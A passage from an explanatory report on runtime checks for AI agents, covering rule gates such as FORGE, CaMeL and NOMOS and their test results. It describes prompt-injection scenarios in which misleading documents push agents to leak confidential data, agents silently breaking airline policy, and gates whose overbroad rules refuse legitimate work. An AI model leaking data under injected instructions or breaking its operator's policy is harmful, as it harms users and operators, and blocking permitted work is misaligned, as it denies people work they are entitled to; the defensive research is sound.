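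A third approach is to build the property into the network, so that it holds without a separate check on each output. Francobaldi (2026), in *SMILE*, notes that most training methods only encourage a property, and presents one meant to guarantee it. The method extends an ordinary network with a component that gives an outer bound on the network's possible outputs. The bound is easier to analyse than the network, and if everything within it satisfies the property, the network does too. Training combines the usual gradual adjustment of the network with an optimisation program that enforces the property.

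Across a range of tasks, SMiLE was about as accurate as methods designed for a single property. Some of the properties relate several inputs, so they are hard to enforce by checking outputs one at a time. For example, a fairness rule might allow a predicted score to change by at most a small amount when only the applicant's sex changes.

With this method, developers must train the network around the property and retrain it if the property changes, whereas they can replace a mask or a shield without touching the model. The method also needs a precise specification, as a verifier does. Francobaldi's applications include forecasting, digit recognition and student admissions, which are far narrower tasks than those of a general-purpose language model.

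## What action checks cost and gain in general-purpose agents

A general-purpose agent takes requests in ordinary language and chooses among many tools, so its designers can't compute every safe state in advance as they can for a robot on a grid. They can still check each tool call against rules before it runs. In tests published in 2026, some of these checks raised the share of tasks that agents completed by more than 10 percentage points, while one cut it by more than half. The results depend on what the rules check, where the facts they rely on come from, and how often the agent would have broken a rule without the check.

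### The path of one tool call

An agent works in a loop. The language model writes a structured call such as `send_email(to, body)`, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. A gate intercepts each call before the tool runs.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a gate named FORGE. Its rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. One rule would suit the email assistant:

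```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The gate blocks an action that sends something to an outsider if both untrusted input and sensitive data have influenced it. Further rules define influence. With the variables renamed, those for untrusted input are:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
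```

The second line refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. For example, an email is tainted if it depends on a summary that depends on a supplier's document. The evaluation still always finishes because the gate has a finite number of recorded facts.

Suppose the assistant reads a supplier's document that contains text meant to mislead it, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address.

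1. The model proposes the email, and FORGE holds the call.
2. FORGE collects facts about the call, the user's identity and role, and the earlier events that may have influenced the call. Here they include the document and the confidential file.
3. The rule engine derives that the email is tainted, that it may carry a secret, and that `Deny` therefore holds.
4. FORGE blocks the email. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the same action, and a default setting decides when no rule applies.
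5. The model receives an explanation in place of the tool's result, with advice not to email outside addresses. It can then try something else.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this rule on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini. The agent leaked data in all five trials when it had only a written instruction not to, and never leaked it with the gate. It still sent a legitimate internal email every time with the gate in place. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the model did more work after each block. The check itself is fast, with a median decision time of less than a millisecond in another test that ran 32 agents at once.

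The rule can still block harmless actions. FORGE can't detect which parts of a conversation the model used, so it records each new message from the model as depending on every earlier message the model was given. Once the assistant has read an untrusted document and a confidential file, the rule blocks every later external email in that conversation, including one that only confirms a lunch booking.

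AgentSpec and Progent are two other rule languages for agents. According to Palumbo and colleagues, both enforce rules deterministically, but neither supports the recursive rules that FORGE uses to trace influence.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. It uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program. For "email Julie a summary of the meeting notes", the plan might be:

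```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
summary = reader("Summarise this", notes)
send_email(to="Julie", body=summary)
```

The second model, called `reader`, processes the notes but has no access to the tools. Misleading text in the notes could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a fourth line to the program. The software that runs the program also labels each value with its origin. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the software uses these labels to check individual tool calls. A policy can, for example, forbid sending private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

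This design rules out tasks whose steps come from the material the agent reads. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the first model can't write the plan because it never reads the email. Other tasks fail because CaMeL, like *CaMeLoT*, must settle every branch of the plan before any tool returns a result, so the agent can't add a step it later finds it needs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. Applying CaMeL to every agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's data policies, so these losses come only from its separation of planning from data. Most failures came from committing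 to a plan early. In several cases, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the plan continued with the wrong data.

The security gain was large for some models and absent for others. On a version of AgentDojo, the collection of hijacking tests that Ray also used, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, averaged over the five models. The remaining attacks succeeded where one agent passed text to another, because the separation between instructions and data was lost there. An extended version of CaMeL that preserves the separation stopped every attack, but lowered success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though attacks designed specifically for that model might.

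Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. About half of each plan covered contingencies that didn't arise. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models, but it improved some smaller open models by up to 19%.

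Screen control also makes it hard to write rules about actions. The call `click(x, y)` might log in, delete a file or open a website, depending on what is at that point. A rule about `send_email` can compare the recipient with a list, but a rule about `click` would need a model to interpret the screen. The gate can therefore make fewer exact checks on a more general tool.

### Blocks that rescue a task

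A gate's effect on task success is the share of tasks it rescues minus the share it ruins with false blocks. Roughly,

change in success = v × r − f × d

where v is the share of tasks in which the gate blocks a violation that would have made the task fail, r is the chance that the agent then succeeds, f is the share of otherwise successful tasks that meet a false block, counted out of all tasks, and d is the chance that the false block ruins the task. If an agent rarely breaks the rules, v is close to zero and a gate can hardly raise task success, however accurate it is.

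*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates where v was high, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench. In these tasks, an agent helps simulated customers under a written policy, but the airline's tools don't enforce that policy. If the agent calls `cancel_reservation` on a ticket that the policy forbids it to cancel, the tool cancels the ticket and reports no error. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

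The researchers wrote four gates as short programs that read the booking database. One checks whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation, another checks baggage charges, a third prevents changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. With these gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts at 26% of the tasks, up from 8%.

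The gain was concentrated in the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose by 19.2 points. In the other 24 it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. Together these account for the total:

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 = 12.4 points

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the same 50 airline tasks with stronger models and four attempts per task. The agents had the written policy in their instructions both with and without the gate.

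| Agent model | Gate | Success without gate | Success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Four short programs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Four short programs | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | FORGE | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | FORGE | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FORGE | 82.5% | 81.0% |

Reddy and colleagues treated their GPT-5.2 result as only suggestive because they hadn't repeated it. The FORGE result makes it more credible, since a different team found a gain with the same model and different rules. The strongest model in the table gained nothing, as the formula predicts for an agent that rarely violates the rules, though one result is weak evidence of a trend.

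The four short programs varied widely in quality. In an audit that pooled several runs, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the agent should have made. Both gates are deterministic, so the baggage gate will make the same mistake every time. Success fell only when the cancellation gate was removed.

The cancellation gate was especially useful in a task where the customer misstates the facts to obtain a refund. The gate takes the facts from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect the result. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without it did so in at most 1 of 16. But a correct block doesn't ensure that the agent recovers. In another task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five attempts.

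Neither team's checks helped much on τ²-bench's retail tasks. FORGE raised average success from 86.3% to 87.4%. On eight retail tasks, the short programs reduced successes from 40 to 37 in 64 attempts, mostly because a coding error blocked corrected calls. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, so a gate mostly repeats their checks.

### A gate that relied on another model

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) also tested gates on τ²-bench and found no significant effect on how often agents made database changes that the task didn't call for. The study covered 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as agents. Without gates, agents made such changes in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones.

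The two studies tested very different things under the same name. Reddy and colleagues' gates looked up facts in the database and applied fixed rules to them. Im's gates asked GPT-4.1 mini whether the evidence supported the proposed change. The model's only evidence was a digest of up to 20 recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the digest was still too long, the software reduced it to 8 messages.

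This digest sometimes left out facts the verifying model needed. In one retail conversation, an order's status appeared 950 characters into a tool's result. The verifying model never received it, rejected a legitimate change five times and caused the task to fail. In another, the digest omitted the messages in which the customer had proved their identity. Cuts like these were more common in retail, where 59.4% of tool results exceeded 800 characters, than in the airline tasks, where 27.5% did. Im didn't fix the digest and repeat the experiment, so it isn't known how much of the result these omissions explain.

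What happened after a rejection also differed. Only one of Im's three versions blocked a change that kept failing the check. Another only recorded the objection, and the third let the agent revise its call up to twice, then allowed it even if it still failed. In the blocking version, the clearest tendency was toward worse results. For GPT-4.1 in retail, 17 conversations that had ended correctly without the gate went wrong with it, while 4 improved. After correction for eight comparisons, even this difference could be due to chance.

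Im's study was also less able to detect a small benefit. It had 150 airline conversations per model in each condition, compared with 250 in Reddy and colleagues' study and 750 in their repeat. It measured whether the agent changed the database when it should have, which is a coarser test than whether it completed the task. For GPT-4.1 mini on the airline tasks, unwanted changes disappeared in 11 paired conversations and appeared in 4, so a modest benefit is still possible. The study shows that a gate working from incomplete evidence can fail to help, but not that exact rules applied to complete records would fail too.

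### Judging the whole conversation

A check on the finished conversation comes too late to stop a cancellation, but an operator can still use it to find mistakes and decide whether an agent is ready for customers. Im had two people label 120 conversations and compared several automatic judges with their labels. The labelers found 11 forbidden changes and 55 fully correct conversations.

| Judge | Forbidden changes missed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
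|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Given the policy, the stronger model caught every forbidden change, but it then also rejected most of the good conversations. The simple rule only compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change. It has an advantage over the models because it uses the benchmark's answer key to determine which tasks call for a change. A business would have to specify this for each type of request. The rule also can't detect an expected change with the wrong content, a common fault in the sample.

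Even after meeting to agree on criteria, the people gave the same verdict on policy compliance in only 74% of conversations. Someone has to decide what the policy means in the disputed cases before an exact rule can be used to check them.

### General rules and false alarms

The airline gates work only for an airline. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five rules meant to apply to almost any agent. Each requires prior approval for one kind of risky action:

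- deleting something
- disabling a protection
- making a payment
- sending data out
- changing a device or a setting

When the rules were applied to recordings of GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, at least one fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. In banking tasks the false alarm rate was 79.2%, because making payments is a normal part of the job.

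Part of the problem is that the recordings contain no approvals. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so it can't ask for permission. A rule that requires approval for payments therefore fires on every payment. Recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, are more realistic in this respect. In 52.5% of the 1,980 conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. The same rules should cause fewer false alarms there, although Kekatos and colleagues didn't measure the rate.

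The 29.3% is also not a rate of failed tasks, because nobody reran the agents with a gate in place. In a real product, the agent could ask the user to approve the payment and then continue, so the user would lose some time but still get the task done. If the gate refused without asking, false blocks would accumulate over a long task, as they do with a learned judge.

Rules that use more details of the task produced fewer false alarms. One rule flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the account's records:

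transfer to p, and p was never a known payee ⇒ flag

The narrower payment rule had a false-alarm rate of 24% in banking, compared with 44% for a rule that flags every unapproved payment, but it detected fewer successful attacks (70.0% instead of 79.2%). A similar rule about email recipients cut false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The banking comparison used only 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless runs pooled from many models.

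The narrower rules may approve something they shouldn't if outsiders can influence the recorded history these rules rely on. Kekatos and colleagues tested accepting a payee only from the answer to a lookup that the agent itself had made. This restriction prevented the manipulation they tried, without reducing detection or adding false alarms.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how gates affected task completion by running GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo. All the agents below also used a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The figures are averages over five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones.

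| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools for each request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with rules about each action's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The strict rules refuse any consequential action once the agent has untrusted content in its context. That condition applies to most useful work, because an agent that books hotels or answers email has to read what other people have written. The origin rules check whether the user asked for the action and where its details came from. They were almost as secure as the strict rules, and the agent completed nearly twice as many harmless tasks under them, though its completion rate was still 21 points lower than with no gate.

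The choice among these defences depends on how much harm an attack could do. Switching from the model-chosen tools to the rules about origin prevents about two more successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks, but the agent completes about 11 fewer of every 100 harmless tasks. That may be worthwhile for an agent that controls a company's bank account, but probably not for one that only drafts replies for a person to review.

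### Why a known policy flatters a gate

FORGE raised average success on τ²-bench but lowered it on AgentDojo, partly because the two benchmarks define success differently. A τ²-bench task succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state, and the written policy helps determine which state is correct. A gate that encodes the policy therefore enforces part of what the benchmark grades. In AgentDojo's harmless tasks, success means doing what the user asked, and the security rules are an additional restriction. These tasks usually involve no violation for the gate to block, so it can do little to raise the score.

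The airline tasks also give agents many chances to break the policy. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues chose because they were rich in such violations, the gates raised success by 30.0 points, compared with 12.4 across all 50 tasks. On another tool-use benchmark, a simple gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks. The researchers looked for a second benchmark with all the features their gates need, including permissive tools, rules that a program can apply using stored data, and tasks that lead agents into violations, but found none.

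They also wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same tasks throughout. They repeated the experiment with new random seeds but no new tasks, so the results show that the gain is stable, but not that it would extend to other requests. The cancellation gate's perfect record is some evidence that it isn't merely fitted to the test tasks. A stronger test would freeze the gates and then give the agent requests that the gate writers had never seen.

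A business that knows its policy this precisely could instead put the check inside the tool, as the retail tools do. The rule would then apply to every agent and employee that uses the tool. This would block the forbidden cancellation just as well, so adding a separate gate afterwards would bring almost no benefit. The gains on the airline tasks therefore reflect the value of enforcing the policy at all more than the value of using a separate gate.

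Outside such settings, the rules themselves may be missing. FORGE needs an explicit policy before the agent starts and doesn't create a new one for each request. Palumbo and colleagues accept this limit because a model that wrote rules during the task might misinterpret the request, and the gate would then enforce the wrong rules. An airline can write its cancellation policy once and apply it to thousands of customers. But the owner of a general-purpose assistant may ask for something that no specific rule covers, and the gate must fall back on broad rules that obstruct legitimate work or on a default that allows the action unchecked.

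## How large a rule set can grow and still be worth having

People can extend a verifiable rule set from a narrow task to a broader one by writing more rules, but only as far as someone can state the right behaviour in advance and keep that statement up to date. Thousands of rules have been worth the effort for a well-documented job, such as working out which parts belong in a computer order. Nobody has written a set that covers everything people ask of a general-purpose assistant. The limit is usually people's capacity to check that the rules match what they want and to keep changing them, rather than the speed of computers.

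### Expert systems and Cyc

An expert system applies if-then rules that engineers write with the help of specialists. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, had about 500 rules. In an evaluation published in 1979, outside specialists rated its advice on ten cases of meningitis at least as highly as advice from Stanford's doctors.

The rules failed just outside that specialty. In 1984 John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reported that MYCIN recommended only two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but the patient might have died long before then from loss of fluid, which MYCIN's rules didn't address.

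XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to configure customers' computer orders, shows how much upkeep a large rule set can need. It started with fewer than 1,000 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987. About half of them changed every year as the company's products changed, which is roughly 12 changes every working day. The company still estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. It could save that much because it applied the same rules to a huge number of similar orders.

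Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to fill gaps like MYCIN's by writing down common sense. His usual example was a skin disease program that would diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts, which had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Lenat had expected that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading, but it never reached that point. Companies used Cyc for particular jobs, but it didn't become the general foundation for other AI systems that Lenat had planned.

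Language models now supply much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff wrote by hand, so the rules in a hybrid system only need to determine what is allowed. But a designer could put those rules in the model's instructions instead of a rule engine.

### Rules in a program or in the instructions

Handschuh and colleagues compared the two options in simulated intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. In the hybrid system, the rules determine each question, what happens after each reply, and the final decision. One model call phrases the question and another judges whether the reply answers it, so each call deals with a single question however long the interview is. In the alternative, a model conducts the whole interview and applies the rules itself.

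They also compared the two designs on other tasks:

| Task | Model alone | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews of up to 48 questions | At least 58 of 60 correct | 60 of 60 correct |
| Interviews of 64 questions | 39 of 60 | All correct |
| Interviews of 96 questions | 31 of 60 | All correct |
| Telephone triage, first version | 274 of 280 | 243 of 280 |
| Telephone triage, after a correction to the hybrid | 274 of 280 | 278 of 280 |
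| Extracting facts with a small open model | 60% | 45% |

The hybrid system made no errors in its 770 interviews. The model alone made 50 errors at the two longest lengths, and Handschuh and colleagues classed 45 of them as unsafe.

The drop after 48 questions is too sudden to come only from small errors adding up. If the model had an independent 0.7% chance of getting each question wrong, and any mistake made the decision wrong, it would get about 38 of 60 interviews right at 64 questions and 31 at 96, close to the real figures. But it would get only about 43 right at 48 questions, where it actually got at least 58. A designer who tests a model on short protocols therefore can't safely predict how it will do on longer ones.

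The hybrid design also made it possible to use weaker models. A model that wasn't allowed to reason before answering got 10 of 30 interviews right on its own and all 30 right with the rules. Of six local models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, one with 9 billion was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid system, but none was good enough on its own.

On easier jobs, such as the shorter interviews, the rules added little or did harm. On a clean set of five documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents a case, compared with 0.72 with the rules, and took a third of the time. The rules didn't save money in long interviews either. Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, and with that discount the two designs cost about the same at 64 and 96 questions.

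A strict quotation rule discarded correct facts from the small model, which couldn't reliably copy the source's exact words. In telephone triage, all the hybrid's errors came from a single fault in the step that judged callers' answers. The researchers found the fault in the recorded verdicts and corrected it in one place. The hybrid was then right in 199 of 200 runs on new callers, about as accurate as the model alone.

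Rules were much better than a model alone at producing complete lists. The test used 100 agreements spread over 376 documents. The model alone answered questions about single agreements correctly, but at a low reasoning setting it got none of six complete lists exactly right. The hybrid system extracted the facts once, derived the lists by rule, and answered all ten questions correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question. Even if every answer after extraction were free, the hybrid would become cheaper only after about 36 questions.

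Handschuh and colleagues fixed the designs and criteria before running these studies, which makes the results more credible. But most of the tasks were synthetic, all the tests used one rule engine, FrameX, and most used one family of models. The interviews also measure only how well a system follows the protocol, so a badly written rule wouldn't count as an error. A 96-question protocol is small compared with XCON's 6,200 rules, so the study supports moving a long policy out of the model's instructions but doesn't show how large that policy can grow.

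### Drafting rules with a language model

Writing rules is far cheaper than it was for the builders of XCON, because a language model can draft one in seconds. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a policy that a claim above 500 francs needs a receipt. In FrameX the rule could be:

```
?C:NeedsReceipt <- ?C:Claim[amount -> ?A] AND ?A > 500.
```

This means that a claim C needs a receipt if its amount A is greater than 500. A checker tests whether the draft is valid FrameX, rejects it if it draws any conclusion other than "needs a receipt", and runs it on cases the model hasn't been given. If the draft fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. A person decides whether to adopt a draft that passes.

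In all five runs, the model eventually produced a rule that passed six hidden cases, three times at the first attempt and twice after repairing the same syntax error. Starting from the same faulty drafts, the first repair worked in 5 of 10 runs when the error message stated only that a semicolon was expected, and in 10 of 10 when it explained the fix. Hidden cases catch only the mistakes they cover. If none of them involves a claim of exactly 500 francs, a draft that wrongly uses "500 or more" also passes.

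Drafts from complete policies contain many more defects. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a 26-billion-parameter model to turn the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into rules for a gate. For each clause, the model selects a condition from a fixed list and the tools that condition should control, rather than writing free-form code. People prepare the list of 34 conditions across three domains and a small program to evaluate each condition. The system drafts the whole rule set five times and keeps the rules that most drafts agree on.

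Automatic checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline candidates (37%) and 7 of 53 retail candidates (13%). The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, but some drafts blocked every tool until that was done, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never authenticate anyone. Other drafts required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status, or relied on information that the tool never receives.

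Removing duplicates and unstable drafts left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate run with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A leading commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, and one of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools. The checks that catch these defects mostly compare the names of conditions, tools and inputs, and need no theorem prover.

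*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and requires a proof. A model writes the policy as a Python function, together with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the function, and uses the program verifier Nagini to prove that the function meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

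The proof connects two things that a model wrote from the same request, so it can succeed even if both contain the same misunderstanding. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person confirming that the conditions match the user's intent. When no user is available, the system chooses the most plausible interpretation itself. In a test that added the components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before the proof step was added, so the test can't show how much security the proof adds.

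A model also extracts the facts that the verified function reads, and it can get them wrong. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions to the model, the input is a request to email two people, one identified by address and the other only by name, and the expected output includes a made-up address for the second person. A proved rule against emailing people outside the company would then be applied to a guessed address.

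*ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a system that starts from larger sources, including government regulations and the policies of online platforms. It extracts rules, refines them until each covers one concrete requirement, and groups them by the actions they concern. For each proposed action, it retrieves only the relevant groups. The rule set can therefore grow without every check reading all of it, but a rule the system fails to retrieve has no effect. The rules also have learned weights, which the system combines into a probability, so its verdicts are less exact than those of a gate that applies fixed rules.

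### What one sentence can lose

The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Yu and colleagues trace how it becomes a rule:

1. The model selects the condition "the cabin is basic economy" and the tool that updates a reservation's flights.
2. The automatic checks confirm that the condition and the tool exist, that the tool receives the reservation number the condition needs, and that no other rule contradicts this one.
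3. The gate then refuses every call to that tool for a basic-economy reservation.

The same tool also changes the cabin. Another clause of the policy allows this, even in basic economy, if customers keep their flights, so the gate can wrongly turn away a customer who wants to pay for a better seat. In a sample of refusals that Yu and colleagues audited, all 15 under this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin. Four of these refusals were definitely wrong. For the other 11, a model acting as judge found grounds for refusal that the gate hadn't checked.

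A second set of rules, written by hand to measure violations, contained the same mistake. It agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals in a replay of recorded airline conversations. The error became apparent when the judge compared individual refusals with the full policy.

Other sentences in the policy force a choice that its writers may never have considered. The airline's agent must describe a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. A person applying the policy can leave open whether one "yes" may cover several announced changes, but a rule has to specify this. Of the changes made by an agent without a gate, 66.3% broke the policy if each change needs its own "yes", and 36.8% did if one "yes" can cover several. The hand-written rules also don't check whether the agent described the change properly, because no simple program can do so.

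A drafted rule can even reverse the meaning of its source. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that prohibited requesting payment when the bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

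Replaying conversations can reveal a rule that blocks too much, but not a missing one. The model found no candidate rules in two of the airline policy's eight sections and four of the retail policy's twelve. Some of those sections may contain nothing to enforce. But of the 40 retail violations that got past the gate, 21 involved two clauses for which the system had produced no rule.

### Whether a person can review the result

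Anyone can read ten rules beside the sentences they came from, but a reviewer would probably still approve the basic-economy rule, because it looks just like its sentence. To see the problem, the reviewer would also have to know that the tool changes cabins and remember the clause that allows cabin changes. This gets harder as the policy and the number of tools grow.

None of these studies measured how well people review rule sets of different sizes. The closest evidence comes from Handschuh and colleagues, who planted one fault in each of a series of policies written as rules, ordinary code or instructions to a model. Automatic checks on the rules found every structural fault at every size. Models reviewing the code and instructions almost always noticed contradictions, but at 64 rules they found an unreachable rule, one that can never apply, in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases. A missing rule was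 harder to spot. At 64 rules, models found it in 3 of 10 reviews of rules and in none of the reviews of code or instructions.

Reviewing a change to a rule set is easier than reviewing the whole set. A computer can run the old and new rules on the same cases and list the decisions that differ. In a small pilot, Handschuh and colleagues gave a model such lists along with the stated reason for each change. The model found a planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and raised a false alarm in one of 30 others. The changes were short and the contradictions plain, so the model might miss harder ones. The list also can't show how a change affects situations missing from the cases.

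Asking a model to check the rules' decisions still leaves people with a lot of work. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 159 actions that their hand-written rules had already classified, and the two disagreed on 77. The model had misread established facts in 30 of these, the rules were wrong in 3, and 1 remained unresolved. The other 43 depended on how to interpret the policy, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes, and only the policy's owner can settle that.

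*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules to decide whether an agent may install a tool and whether it may use the tool for a particular task. The rules always give the same verdict on the same facts, and an auditor can trace each verdict to the rules behind it. Ravindran and Deochake distinguish this determinism from correctness, since a wrong rule or a missing exception will produce a wrong verdict every time the same facts come up. The rules gave the right verdict in all 20 usage scenarios, but Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. They recommend using scenarios written by other people and altering rules to test whether anything detects the change.

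### Exceptions, conflicts and changes

Ravindran and Deochake found that their rules took negligible computing time to run. Most of the effort went into choosing the terms, writing the policies, defining exceptions for legitimate behaviour and checking the results.

Their tests on 16 tools show why exceptions take so much work. Eight were harmless and eight were malicious variants of real tools. The rules rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones when they used the tools' descriptions and observed behaviour. Adding an analysis of the source code let them reject a seventh malicious tool, but they also rejected two harmless ones. One of those two was a terminal controller that can run programs and capture the screen, which an administrator may well need. An exception for terminal controllers would restore it, but one of the malicious tools was a modified terminal controller, so the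 exception would have to separate the two by what they do with the data they read.

Rules that are reasonable alone can also conflict. NOMOS checks that no rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy that same rule. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can still block each other if each forbids the action that would satisfy the other. Their system loads such a pair without a warning. Ten rules form 45 pairs, which a person could examine in an afternoon, but XCON's 6,200 rules formed about 19 million. A computer can search pairs for known kinds of conflict, but someone has to define those kinds, and some conflicts involve three or more rules.

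Cyc's builders dealt with contradictions by dividing its knowledge into thousands of contexts. Statements had to be consistent within a context but could contradict those in another. When rules conflict, a gate more often applies the strictest one. This is safe in that a new prohibition never permits anything the old rules blocked, but wrongful refusals accumulate as rules are added. If each of 100 rules wrongly refuses 0.1% of legitimate actions, independently of the others, together they refuse about 9.5%.

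The strictest verdict can be worth this drawback when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Handschuh and colleagues cite, but didn't rerun, a hackathon project's test of an invoice-paying agent on 300 invoices it should have refused and 200 it should have paid. The agent paid 178 of the bad invoices when it used only a model and 89 when it used only coded checks. When either could stop a payment, it paid none of the bad invoices and held back 7 of the good ones. In an earlier test, before the hackathon team had added some of the checks, the combination paid 29 of 600 bad invoices.

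Policies also change after the rules are in place. Models can draft revisions to the rules, and old test cases can reveal unintended effects. In an example based on the EU regulation on compensation for air passengers, Handschuh and colleagues report that one drafted change fixed all six failing cases without breaking any others. At XCON's rate of change, a set of ten rules would need about five such revisions a year, while a set of 6,200 would need about 12 each working day. Even with this help, a person would have to decide whether each revision matched the new policy, and some of the old test cases would be out of date.

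### More rules or broader rules

A rule is worth keeping if the harm that it alone prevents outweighs the loss from the legitimate work that it alone blocks, plus the effort of maintaining it. The first few rules usually cover the most common violations, so later ones tend to prevent less but still need maintenance. Two of Yu and colleagues' ten rules accounted for 84% of the gate's refusals in the airline tests, as did one of five rules in the retail tests. A rule that rarely applies can still be worth keeping if it prevents something disastrous, such as emptying an account.

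Instead of adding rules, designers can write broader ones. Yu and colleagues turned a one-page banking policy into three rules and tested them against nine kinds of attack. Seven of the nine depended on whether the user had named the payment's recipient or dealt with them before. One rule about recipients can therefore stop many attacks, and it doesn't have to grow as attackers word their messages in new ways.

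Such rules don't suit every job. In a workplace messaging system, an agent's ordinary work often involves opening a link or writing to a channel it found in someone else's message. A similar rule there cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. An assistant that handles both payments and messages would need different rules for each.

Maintaining a separate small rule set for each job keeps every set readable, but it misses some dangers that arise when jobs are combined. In one of Ravindran and Deochake's examples, a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects are each acceptable to use alone, but copying records from the database into a GitHub project is not. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and whoever adds another must consider how it combines with each of the existing twenty. A broad rule against sending any sensitive data outside would cover all the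 pairs, but it would also block a report that a customer is waiting for.

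## Checkers for proofs, code and exact answers

A small proof-checking program can check a proof about prime numbers or a proof that a piece of software never crashes, and nobody has to add rules to it for a new subject. A rule set written for an airline, by contrast, has to grow with the airline's policies and is no use to a hospital. Proof checkers are the best evidence that a verifiable checker need not be narrow. Their generality mattered less when people had to write every proof themselves, but in 2026 language models wrote proofs millions of lines long.

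### How a proof assistant works

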